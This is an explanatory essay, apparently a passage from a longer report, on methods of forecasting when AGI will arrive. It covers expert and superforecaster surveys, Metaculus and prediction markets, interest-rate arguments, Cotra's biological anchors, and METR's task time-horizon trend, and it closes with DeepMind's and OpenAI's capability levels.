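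The AGI question avoids the worst of this because it asks for the probability of a majority verdict rather than a share of votes. But the answer still combines the chance that AGI arrives with the chance that the panel would recognise it. Someone who is 85% sure of AGI this century and 94% sure that the panel would recognise it should answer 80%. A three-year panel will also have ended long before 2050, so somebody would have to assemble a new one to decide who was right.

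### Disagreement about capability and about effects

In August 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests what AI agents can do, published a pilot survey of 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, run with the Forecasting Research Institute. The survey was about the kind of sharp acceleration in AI progress that might follow if AI took over AI research. Participants forecast growth in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. The acceleration would count if effective compute grew by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

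The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that tests had shown AI outperforming human researchers on month-long, open-ended projects. The superforecasters' median rose to 18%, while the experts' barely moved, to 20.5%. Most of the disagreement about acceleration therefore seems to have been about whether AI would get that good at research. Learning that AI had beaten people at day-long research tasks would have given either group little new information, because many of them already expected it by 2027.

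The experts and superforecasters disagreed much more about what would happen to society, and that disagreement persisted. The survey included four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a tenfold acceleration. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived. Superforecasters were split on that, but they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent the extreme outcomes either way.

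With eighteen participants, one or two people can move a median a long way, and METR calls the results only suggestive. But Karger and colleagues found a similar pattern among many more people in their study of AI's economic effects, a Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago working paper from March 2026. They could see the pattern because they asked for a forecast under each scenario. A single overall forecast can't show why two economists both expect 58% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050. One may expect remarkable AI that employers absorb easily, and the other mediocre AI that displaces a lot of clerks.

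In LEAP's eighth wave, by contrast, experts and superforecasters had nearly the same opinion of AI's effects. On Silver's scale, experts gave a 24% chance to level 9 and 11% to level 10 by 2040, and superforecasters gave 23% and 8.5%. The obvious difference between the two studies is who counted as an expert. METR chose people with technical experience in AI or a history of forecasting it, whereas economists and policy researchers made up more than half of LEAP's experts in the second wave. Superforecasters look more sceptical than AI specialists, but about as sceptical as a panel that includes many economists and policy researchers.

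LEAP's tenth wave, in June and July 2026, covered the effects of AI progress at different speeds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that even if progress is rapid, the median expert expects advanced economies to be growing 5% a year in 2050, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The median expert gives only a one-in-ten chance of growth of 10% or more. Many panelists evidently expect very capable AI but not explosive economic growth.

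### Metaculus

Anyone can register on Metaculus, make a forecast and revise it, and the site combines the answers into a single curve. Many of the AGI dates that people quote come from two of its questions. Anthony (2020), a user of the site, posted one in January 2020 about "weakly general" AI, which doesn't require robotics. Barnett (2020) added a harder one, *When will the first general AI system be devised*, in August.

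Barnett's question requires a single system to meet every criterion. The first is a two-hour Turing test, reproduced in Manifold's copy of the question, *When will the first general AI system be devised*. The system must reliably pass while exchanging text, images and audio with judges who are trying to expose it as a machine. It must also answer exam questions across many subjects, solve programming problems and assemble a model car from instructions. Finally, its makers must announce it publicly.

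According to 80,000 Hours, the median Metaculus forecast for AGI in 2020 was about fifty years away. By early 2025 the median was 2030, and it has changed considerably since. Longterm Wiki, a reference site, saved copies of the Metaculus question in early 2026 that show part of how the forecast changed.

| Date of forecast | Median for general AI | Years away | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| About February 2025 | April 2030 | 5.2 | Metaculus |
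| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 | 8.0 | Barnett |
| Late October 2025 | June 2033 | 7.6 | Anthony |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 | 7.1 | Longterm Wiki |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 | 6.5 | Longterm Wiki |
| Mid-2026 | November 2030 | 4.3 | Metaculus |

The median forecast moved three and a half years later over eight months, then almost three years earlier over the next nine. Over the same period, the number of forecasters grew from about 1,500 to 1,900. Some of the movement may come from the new forecasters, an ambiguity that a fixed panel removes.

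Between October 2025 and mid-2026, the late end of the middle half of the curve moved almost nine years earlier, from 2045 to 2036, while the early end moved by about seven months and stayed within 2028. Forecasts on Metaculus' easier question, *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, have been steadier. The median was December 2026 in about December 2024 and September 2027 by mid-2026.

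Metaculus forecasters predict 2030 and LEAP's superforecasters predict 2047, although both groups include serious forecasters and answered within a few months of each other. They were predicting different events, since an AI could pass Metaculus's four fixed tests and still be worse than a good tax lawyer at a fifth of a tax lawyer's work. People who choose to answer an AGI question on Metaculus are also probably more interested in AI than the average superforecaster. Nobody can tell how much each difference contributes to the gap until one group answers the other's question.

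Prediction platforms have a good general record. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, 2026) describes research on about a million resolved questions from four platforms. The forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas. The questions looked hours to years ahead, not decades. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best people at conventional questions. Researchers still need to learn how this skill decays on less conventional ones, and the date of AGI is a highly unconventional question.

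### Long-dated markets

Metaculus users stake only their reputation. Prediction markets require bets, which should reward the well informed, but betting works badly when the answer is decades away. Manifold's copy of the general AI question had an expected date of 2036. It had only 23 traders, all using play money, so a couple of determined users could have shifted that date.

With real money, the price of a long-dated contract would understate traders' probabilities unless the market paid interest on stakes. Suppose a contract pays $1 if AGI arrives by 2050, and a trader in 2026 thinks the chance is 60%. Over 24 years, a safe bond paying 4% a year turns $1 into about $2.56, so the trader shouldn't pay more than 0.60/2.56, or about 23 cents, for the contract. Anyone who read that price as a probability would conclude that AGI by 2050 was unlikely, though the trader thinks it is likely. The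 price might be lower still because the payout could be worth little if AGI made everyone rich, and would be worth nothing if it killed everyone.

### Interest rates

In a January 2023 post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish start from this last point and try to infer AGI forecasts from the bond market, where huge sums are at stake decades ahead. They argue that people save less if they expect to be much richer later, or if they expect to be dead. With fewer savings available to lend, borrowers have to pay more. Expecting transformative AI should therefore raise long-term real interest rates (rates after inflation), whether people think it will go well or badly.

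The argument uses the Ramsey rule, a standard formula in economics:

*r* = *ρ* + *σg*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and *g* is the expected growth rate. *ρ* measures how much people discount the future, including for the chance that they won't live to see it, and *σ* measures how strongly they prefer to spread their spending evenly over time. Chow and colleagues set *ρ* at 1% and *σ* at 1. The interest rate is then 3% if growth is 2% a year, and 31% if growth is 30%, which they use as the mark of transformative AI. A 3% annual risk of extinction would raise *ρ*, and therefore the interest rate, by about three percentage points.

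Actual rates were far lower. The American 30-year real rate ended 2022 at 1.6%, and in 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at a yield of −2.4%. Chow and colleagues concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within 30 to 50 years or the market was badly wrong, in which case investors could profit by betting that rates would rise. They thought market rates were the strongest evidence against timelines of under ten years.

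Chow, Halperin and Mazlish also looked for evidence that people behave as the theory requires. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), the academic version of their argument, finds that higher growth expectations go with higher long-term real interest rates. Evidence on extinction is harder to find, so they looked at how individuals respond to changes in their expected lifespan. In Malawi, a new AIDS treatment that lengthened lives led people to save more. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college.

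The weakest step in the argument is the assumption that AGI would bring 30% growth. LEAP's median expert expects 5% growth in 2050 if AI progress is rapid, which gives an interest rate of 6% in the same formula. If investors gave rapid progress a one-in-four chance and expected 2% growth otherwise, the rate would be roughly 3.75%, less than a percentage point above normal. An ageing population or a change in government borrowing could easily mask a rise that small. Even on Metaculus, the median forecast for world growth five years after AGI is 7.4%, though only 35 people have answered. Low rates are some evidence against imminent explosive growth, but they are compatible with AGI arriving soon and changing the economy slowly.

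Other economists dispute whether interest rates would rise. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing". If AI will produce things that money can't buy today, such as a drug that adds twenty healthy years, people have a reason to save for them. Caleb Maresca, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), modelled an economy in which people own different assets. In the model, AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the safe interest rate falls to near zero. The gains can go mainly to shareholders, while the people who set the price of safe bonds expect to have less to spend.

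Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, studied how interest rates move on AI news, rather than their level. They tracked US government bond yields around 30 release dates of major AI models between November 2022 and December 2025. They counted a release as good news about the speed of progress if the Metaculus date for general AI moved earlier around that time. Long-term yields fell around the releases, although the simple theory predicts a rise. They fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls were concentrated around the good-news releases.

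Thirty events in three busy years is a small sample, and yields seem to have begun falling before the releases, which could reflect early access to the models or something unrelated. The pattern held, however, when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases and when they controlled for other economic news. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) extends the method to open models, which anyone can download. Yields rose around releases of open models and fell around releases of closed ones, which a single effect of "AI news" would not easily explain.

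The simplest model, taken at face value, implies that investors lowered their expectations of growth, or of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance, each time AI improved. Andrews and Farboodi also consider explanations like Maresca's. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* offers another explanation, which is that AI makes the American government more likely to be able to pay its debts, so its bonds become safer. Andrews and Farboodi say that their data can't distinguish between these explanations. If long-term rates fell to near zero, Chow and colleagues' formula would imply that investors no longer expected transformative AI, but in Maresca's model the same fall would be consistent with investors expecting it.

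## Extrapolating from computing power and task length

Trend extrapolation is easier to argue with than a panel's median or a bond yield, because it shows the reasoning behind the date and critics can point to the number they dispute. Forecasters usually extrapolated computing power in the past, but since 2025 many have preferred the length of the tasks that AI can complete.

### Biological anchors

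Ajeya Cotra, then at the foundation Open Philanthropy, made the best-known forecast based on computing power in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020). Cotra estimated when transformative AI would arrive, using the human brain as a guide to how much computation it would take.

The first step was to estimate how much computation a brain does. Cotra's colleague Joseph Carlsmith had done this in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Signals cross the brain's synapses roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. If reproducing the effect of each signal takes 1 to 100 arithmetic operations, a computer would need 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ operations per second. Carlsmith thought 10¹⁵ was more likely than not to be enough. Cotra assumed that AI would be less efficient than the brain and allowed about ten times as much.

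Training such a system takes far more computation than running it for a second, and nobody knows how much more. Cotra used six different guesses, called "anchors", and gave each a weight.

| Anchor | What training would require | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | As much computation as one brain does while growing up | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | Current methods, with feedback on each attempt within seconds or minutes | 20% |
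| Neural network, medium horizon | The same, with feedback after hours or days | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | The same, with feedback after months or years | 15% |
| Genome | A model with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, and feedback after years | 10% |
| Evolution | As much computation as all animals' brains have done since neurons evolved | 10% |

The remaining 10% covered the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough. Growing up takes about 10⁹ seconds, so at 10¹⁵ operations per second the lifetime anchor starts from 10²⁴ operations. The evolution anchor is about 10⁴¹ operations, so the anchors span some 17 orders of magnitude.

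Cotra then projected how much computation a developer could afford. The price of computing would halve about every two and a half years. Spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and double every two years after that. Better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. Together, these trends would multiply the effective computation a developer could afford by about 2^(0.4 + 0.5 + 0.4), or 2.5, each year, which is a factor of ten every 2.6 years.

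The last step is to estimate when the largest training run will reach the computing power that transformative AI requires. If the best training run of 2025 were worth 10²⁷ operations and transformative AI needed 10³⁴, the gap of seven orders of magnitude would close in about 18 years, in 2043. Cotra also set ceilings, such as limiting spending to about 1% of GDP, so the more demanding anchors take longer to reach than this arithmetic suggests. The weighted average of the anchors gave a median of around 2050.

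In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved the median to about 2040 and raised the chance of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. Cotra did so mainly because of two new judgments, that AI able to automate AI research would be transformative enough and that training with quick feedback was more likely to produce it. The brain estimates had little effect on the change.

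Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, objected in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that brains and computers use computation so differently that the amount one uses is almost no guide to the amount the other needs. Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied that the anchors are more useful for bounding the date than for choosing one. That is a reasonable defence, but the bounds are 17 orders of magnitude apart, so the median depends heavily on the anchors' weights, which are a matter of judgement.

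Cotra's assumed growth rates have held up less well than the comparisons with biology. Forecasters now usually combine hardware and software progress into a single measure, effective compute. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, by Thomas Kwa, assumes that computation is growing 2.6-fold a year and efficiency fivefold, so effective compute grows 13-fold a year, or one order of magnitude every eleven months. Most of the difference from Cotra's projection comes from algorithmic efficiency, which Cotra expected to improve by only about a third each year. Kwa calls these inputs educated guesses, but even half that efficiency growth would be much faster than Cotra expected. Consistent with this faster growth, Sarma and colleagues report that central estimates from models based on computing power now fall in the 2030s.

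### Letting AI speed up the research

Cotra's calculation does not include the effect of AI helping to build better AI. Tom Davidson, also then at Open Philanthropy, added this feedback in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds* (2023). In his model, as effective compute grows, AI can do a larger share of cognitive work, including designing chips and algorithms. Better chips and algorithms then raise effective compute again, as does the extra investment that capable AI attracts. Davidson used the model to estimate the time between AI that could do 20% of cognitive tasks (weighted by economic value) and AI that could do all of them. His median estimate was about three years.

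An example shows why the feedback matters. Suppose AGI is four orders of magnitude away, and each would take researchers a year without AI. If AI does 20% of the research work during the first, 40% during the second, 60% during the third and 80% during the fourth, and each takes as long as the work left to people, the four steps take 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 years. AGI then arrives in two years instead of four.

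The example leaves out experiments, which need chips however many researchers there are, and some economists think this would cancel most of the gain. There is now a little evidence on this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at the company. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that the strongest claims about bottlenecks were wrong, because a speed-up that large had already happened. But a shortage of chips could still slow progress later, which Davidson thinks was always the more plausible concern.

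### METR's time horizon

Effective compute is an input to AI, so forecasters who use it still have to guess how much AGI would need. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) measured what AI models can do. They gave the same tasks to people and to AI models, and used the time people took as the length of each task. They then estimated each model's 50% time horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

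The original set had 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest took people about a second and the longest 30 hours. Identifying which of four files is a shell script took three seconds, fixing a bug in the input files for a molecular simulation took nine minutes, and making a program for testing trading strategies run thirty times faster took eight hours.

To time the tasks, METR hired professionals with about five years' experience on average, who made over 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts. Researchers estimated the length of 21 tasks because they had no usable timings for them.

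Each model then tried each task about eight times, and Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to its successes and failures:

*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*β*(log *h* − log *t*)))

Here *p* is the chance of success, *t* is the length of the task, *h* is the model's 50% horizon (the task length at which *p* is 50%) and *β* is how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. A model with a two-hour horizon and a *β* of 0.86 (using natural logarithms) has an 80% chance of success on a 24-minute task and a 12% chance on a 20-hour one. This slope is fairly typical, since Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

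People often misread the result. A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, and the AI usually finishes them much faster. The AI's chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. Of the tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

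The horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, and 110 minutes for o3, released in 2025. Plotted on a logarithmic scale against release date, the horizons of the leading models fall close to a straight line. Its slope gives a doubling time of about seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days).

### The 2026 measurements

By the end of 2025 the best models could do most of the tasks in METR's set. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and raised the number of eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The doubling times, in days, changed as follows.

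| Models included | Original tasks | Version 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 | 196 |
| Since 2023 | 165 | 131 |
| Since 2024 | 109 | 89 |

The first row matches partly because the new version keeps the old estimates for the earliest models. In the other rows, the new tasks made progress look faster by lowering GPT-4's horizon and raising GPT-5's. METR thinks the new tasks are an improvement, but says they probably measure a slightly different trend.

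The new tasks also soon became too easy to measure the newest models reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that two and a half months later Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about twelve hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein, as quoted in the newsletter Understanding AI. In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, along with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. People had timed only five of the 31 longest tasks, and the lengths of the others were estimates.

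On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements that added much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing an account in The Information, reports that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of task models can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

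### From a trend to a date

Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. New employees often start to be useful after about a month, so an AI that could handle a month-long task might be able to learn a job as a person does.

Suppose the best model in April 2026 had an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours, which is about a fifth of the 16 hours where METR's measurements became unreliable. The number of doublings needed to reach a month is

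log₂(167 / 3.1) = log₂(53.9) = 5.75

At four months per doubling, that takes 23 months and gives March 2028. At seven months per doubling, it takes 40 months and gives August 2029.

The forecast date depends less on the starting time horizon than on the doubling time. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in the human timings. A systematic error in those timings could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the forecast date by five to eight months. Choosing a doubling time of seven months instead of four moves the date by seventeen months.

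These are dates for a score on software tasks. Getting from there to AGI takes several more assumptions.

### Which horizon would count

A 50% success rate is poor for most jobs. In a January note on the method's limits, METR (2026) says that some work isn't worth automating below a 98% success rate, because failures are damaging or hard to spot. A month may also be too short a task length. The table starts from the same model in April 2026 and assumes the fitted curve keeps its slope.

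| Target | Doublings | Four months each | Seven months each |
|---|---|---|---|
| One month at 50% | 3.4 | June 2027 | April 2028 |
| One month at 80% | 5.75 | March 2028 | August 2029 |
| One month at 98% | 9.9 | August 2029 | Early 2032 |
| One year at 80% | 9.3 | May 2029 | September 2031 |

When task length grows exponentially, even a large change in the target length has a fairly small effect on the forecast date. Requiring a year of work instead of a month multiplies the length by twelve but delays the date by only 14 to 25 months, so forecasters who disagree about the threshold may still agree on the decade. AI Futures' *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that Daniel Kokotajlo cut the 80% horizon needed for an Automated Coder from three years to one. At four months per doubling, that change brings the date forward by about six months.

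The 98% row is the least trustworthy. METR fits one slope to each model's whole curve, so it doesn't measure performance at high success rates separately. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 varied tasks in each range of lengths, and even a few faulty tasks would ruin the result.

Nobody has settled what a year-long horizon would mean, either. METR's original tasks are self-contained, whereas most projects that take people months involve colleagues. A three-year horizon might mean that an AI could do a three-year project with regular advice from a manager, or that it could do one without any advice. METR says there is no right answer, because none of its original tasks involved a continuing exchange with a person.

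### Whether coding stands for other work

Horizons vary between kinds of work. METR found that they were similar for mathematics and software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes.

METR replies that other areas show similar exponential growth from a lower starting point. If so, computer use, with a time horizon 40 to 100 times shorter than software's, would be 5.3 to 6.6 doublings behind. At four months per doubling, that is a delay of about two years, which is short compared with the gap between most AGI forecasts.

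But this works only if the gap stays the same size and if length predicts difficulty in the other kind of work, which it often doesn't. OpenAI found that the price of a freelance software job, which should roughly follow the hours involved, didn't correlate with an AI's success at it. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, cite research that found the same problem across a broad range of economically useful tasks.

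The original tasks were also unusually tidy. A computer could score all of them automatically, and *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that reinforcement learning works best on such tasks. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks for "messiness", such as whether the situation keeps changing. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate on these as on the less messy ones. In a separate test on METR's own code, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained it, and the AI models' results fitted the contractors' times. A one-week horizon is therefore closer to a week of work by a newcomer than by an experienced employee.

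Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the trend with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, horizons projected from general benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those on OpenAI's real work and 41 times as long as those on Google's. If that gap were constant, it would add a further delay of about 20 months. Naam argues that it is widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did. Four months of data from one company can't establish a trend, and Naam's projections are not METR's own measurements. Still, a widening gap would damage this method more than any other finding, because no fixed number of extra doublings could correct for it.

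Another reply is that AI doesn't need to be good at everything before AGI is close. If it can do AI research, it can help to remove its other weaknesses, as in Davidson's model. METR's November update included research tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So in autumn 2026, the skill this reply relies on was improving less visibly than coding.

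### Whether growth is faster than exponential

An AGI's time horizon should arguably be infinite, because an AGI could do any task a person can, however long, and a person who can do a one-year project can usually do a two-year one. An exponential curve never reaches infinity. METR accepts that this is a good argument for expecting each doubling of the time horizon eventually to take less time than the last.

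How much the date changes depends on the target. The table starts again from 3.1 hours in April 2026, and the first doubling takes four months.

| Length of each doubling | 80% horizon reaches one month | Horizon becomes infinite |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same | March 2028 | Never |
| 5% shorter than the last | December 2027 | December 2032 |
| 10% shorter than the last | October 2027 | August 2029 |

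The three cases give nearly the same date for a one-month horizon, so the next year or two of data will barely help distinguish them. But the dates for an infinite horizon differ by more than three years between the second and third rows, and the first row has no such date. METR notes that changing this one assumption can move the AI Futures Project's date for an Automated Coder from 2028 to 2050.

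The data are inconclusive. In March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a hyperbolic curve, which reaches infinity at a finite date. Doubling times have fallen since, but this may have been a single drop rather than a continuing decline. For instance, it could reflect companies' decision to spend far more on reinforcement learning from 2024, and they can't keep multiplying its share of their budgets. METR's Tom Cunningham has also pointed out that errors in the estimated lengths of the longest tasks could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

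Growth could also turn out slower for reasons unrelated to AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for AI, instead of assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. Beyond 30 hours, where the old tasks stopped, difficulty could rise gently or steeply, and a forecaster who simply extends the line assumes it does neither. Nguyen and Fithian's own scores for the models' underlying ability followed almost the same path as METR's published horizons, so their result casts more doubt on the extrapolation than on the record of past growth.

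### If growth in computing slows

Companies can't keep multiplying their spending on chips forever. If growth in computing power has driven the trend in task length, the trend should slow when spending stops growing as fast. Kwa and colleagues list this among the most likely causes of a slowdown, and note that AI-assisted research could instead speed up the trend.

METR's simpler model assumes that growth in computing power falls from 2.6-fold a year in 2029 to twofold in 2030, then gradually to 1.25-fold by 2058. Both dates for a one-month horizon at 80% come before 2030, so this slowdown would not affect them. It would delay more distant targets. If the horizon doubles every seven months until the end of 2029 and every fourteen months after that, an 80% horizon of one year arrives in mid-2033 instead of September 2031.

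Better algorithms would partly offset slower growth in computing power. If algorithmic efficiency rose fivefold a year, effective compute would still grow more than sixfold a year with computing power growing only 1.25-fold. But researchers need chips to test new algorithms, so efficiency gains would probably slow too. Kwa's model accounts for this dependence on chips, rules out self-accelerating growth, and assumes AI never automates all of the research. Even with these assumptions, its median date for automating 99% of AI research and development is 2032.

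Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Kwa's model gives a later date only if software improvements become much harder to find and each one also automates little extra work. This is a strong conclusion to draw from a model with eight parameters and about fifteen hours' work. Kwa wanted to test the model on earlier years, but AI did so little AI research before 2025 that there is almost no data to test it against.

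## Scales that sort AI systems into levels

Capability scales try to cover everything an AI can do, whereas METR's time horizon tracks one kind of ability. The scales sort systems into levels, much as the car industry grades self-driving cars. The two best-known scales come from Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and people often read their levels as a sign of how soon AGI will arrive.

### DeepMind's levels of AGI

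Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, compared nine earlier definitions of AGI and related ideas, from the Turing test to OpenAI's charter. They drew six principles from the comparison:

1. Judge an AI by what it can do. It doesn't have to think like a person or be conscious.
2. Consider both how many tasks it can do and how well it does them.
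3. Count cognitive tasks, including learning new skills and knowing when to ask for help, but don't require physical ones.
4. Count what the AI could do, whether or not anyone has deployed it.
5. Test it on realistic tasks that people value, even if these are hard to score automatically.
6. Describe stages on the way to AGI instead of a single finish line.

The resulting scale has two dimensions, performance and generality. A narrow system does one task or a clearly defined set of tasks, while a general one does a wide range of non-physical tasks. (Level 0 is for technology without AI, such as a calculator.)

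| Level | Performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT in 2023 |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 | None |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | The chess computer Deep Blue | None |
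| 5. Superhuman | Better than everyone | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | None |

The percentiles refer to people who have the relevant skill, so an AI's English prose is compared only with that of fluent, literate adults. A system's overall level is the one it reaches on most tasks. In September 2023 the leading chatbots were Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other tasks, including mathematics, so Morris and colleagues rated them Emerging overall. The paper's 2025 revision renamed level 4, previously "Virtuoso", and still listed no general system above level 1.

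A separate scale for autonomy runs from 0, where a person does everything, to 5, where the AI acts alone. At the levels in between, the AI is a tool, a consultant, a collaborator or an expert that leads the work under human guidance. More capable AI makes more autonomy possible, but people can still choose less. A driving instructor, for example, may want a car with no automation even when fully self-driving ones are on sale. A forecast of when Exceptional AGI will arrive would therefore not be a forecast of when AI will act alone.

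*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of ways to classify AI, reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel object to this scale because it treats generality as all or nothing. They propose five degrees of generality, and an AI at the highest degree can do every human cognitive task.

### OpenAI's five levels

OpenAI presented its own scale to staff in July 2024, according to a Bloomberg report carried by TechCentral.

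| Level | Name | What the AI can do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chatbots | Hold a conversation |
| 2 | Reasoners | Solve basic problems as well as someone with a doctorate and no tools |
| 3 | Agents | Spend several days taking actions for a user |
| 4 | Innovators | Come up with innovations |
| 5 | Organisations | Do the work of an organisation |

Executives told staff that the company was at level 1 and close to level 2. They called the scale a work in progress and said they might change it after feedback.

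Goldman (2024), in *OpenAI announced a new scale to track AI progress*, noted that OpenAI's scale doesn't mention AGI, which could be level 4, level 5 or a level still to come. This mattered commercially because OpenAI's board had the power to decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft's licence covered only pre-AGI technology. Goldman suspected that OpenAI was being vague deliberately.

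### What a date would require

To get a date from either scale, a forecaster has to supply a test for each level, a reason to expect AI systems to reach the levels in order, and an estimate of the time between them.

Morris and colleagues chose not to propose a test or set an exact pass mark. They expect that a general AI would have to pass a very high percentage of tasks at a given level, though probably not all of them. An AI that matched the median skilled adult on 85% of the tasks in some future test would be Competent if the pass mark were 80%, but only Emerging if it were 90%. If the AI was improving slowly on the tasks it failed, the choice of pass mark could move the date of "Competent AGI" by years.

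Without a test, whether a system counts as AGI is a matter of opinion, as it was when OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. In Axios's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, says he personally believes OpenAI has reached AGI, but leaves users to decide whether Astra qualifies.

*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* (2025) has five levels, from 0 to 4, with numerical thresholds for each. At level 1, for instance, a system must use at least three tools and succeed at least 60% of the time when conditions change slightly. At level 2, it must keep improving itself for seven days in a row in at least one field. Thresholds like these could settle whether a system has reached a level, but they don't help estimate how long it will take to reach the next level.

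The level numbers only rank the levels, so they don't help with that either. Suppose skill at some task follows a bell curve among skilled adults, and AI improves by one standard deviation a year. Moving up one level on DeepMind's scale would then take about 15 months from the 50th percentile to the 90th, about a year from there to the 99th, and two and a half years from there to beating the best of a million people.

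That example also assumes steady progress on one task, but reaching a general level depends on the slower tasks too. Morris and colleagues expect uneven progress between levels, and think it may speed up once AI can learn new skills for itself. Stage simulations try to estimate how long it takes to move between levels.

### Whether the levels come in order

DeepMind's performance levels are ordered by definition, since an AI at the 90th percentile (Expert) has also passed the 50th (Competent). An AI could still jump two levels at once.

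An AI that reaches one of OpenAI's levels has not necessarily reached the levels below it. The levels look more like five different uses of AI than five amounts of one thing. A bakery is an organisation, and it can run well even if none of its staff has a doctorate or has invented anything. Similarly, an AI might manage a delivery business (level 5) without inventing anything (level 4), or invent something useful without being able to work alone for days (level 3).

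In 2026 AI did some work that sounds like level 4, most clearly the Millennium Prize solution that OpenAI published in September. Its performance at level 3 was still uneven that year. Todd, in *Do we already have AGI?*, wrote that the models of early 2026 were worse than almost everyone at managing tasks that took more than a couple of days, such as organising a contractor to decorate a bathroom. They also struggled to run a vending machine when somebody was trying to scam them.

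That spring, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18% on long tasks in unfamiliar environments. Newer models have since replaced both, and by November the best models could finish some tasks that take a person a working week.

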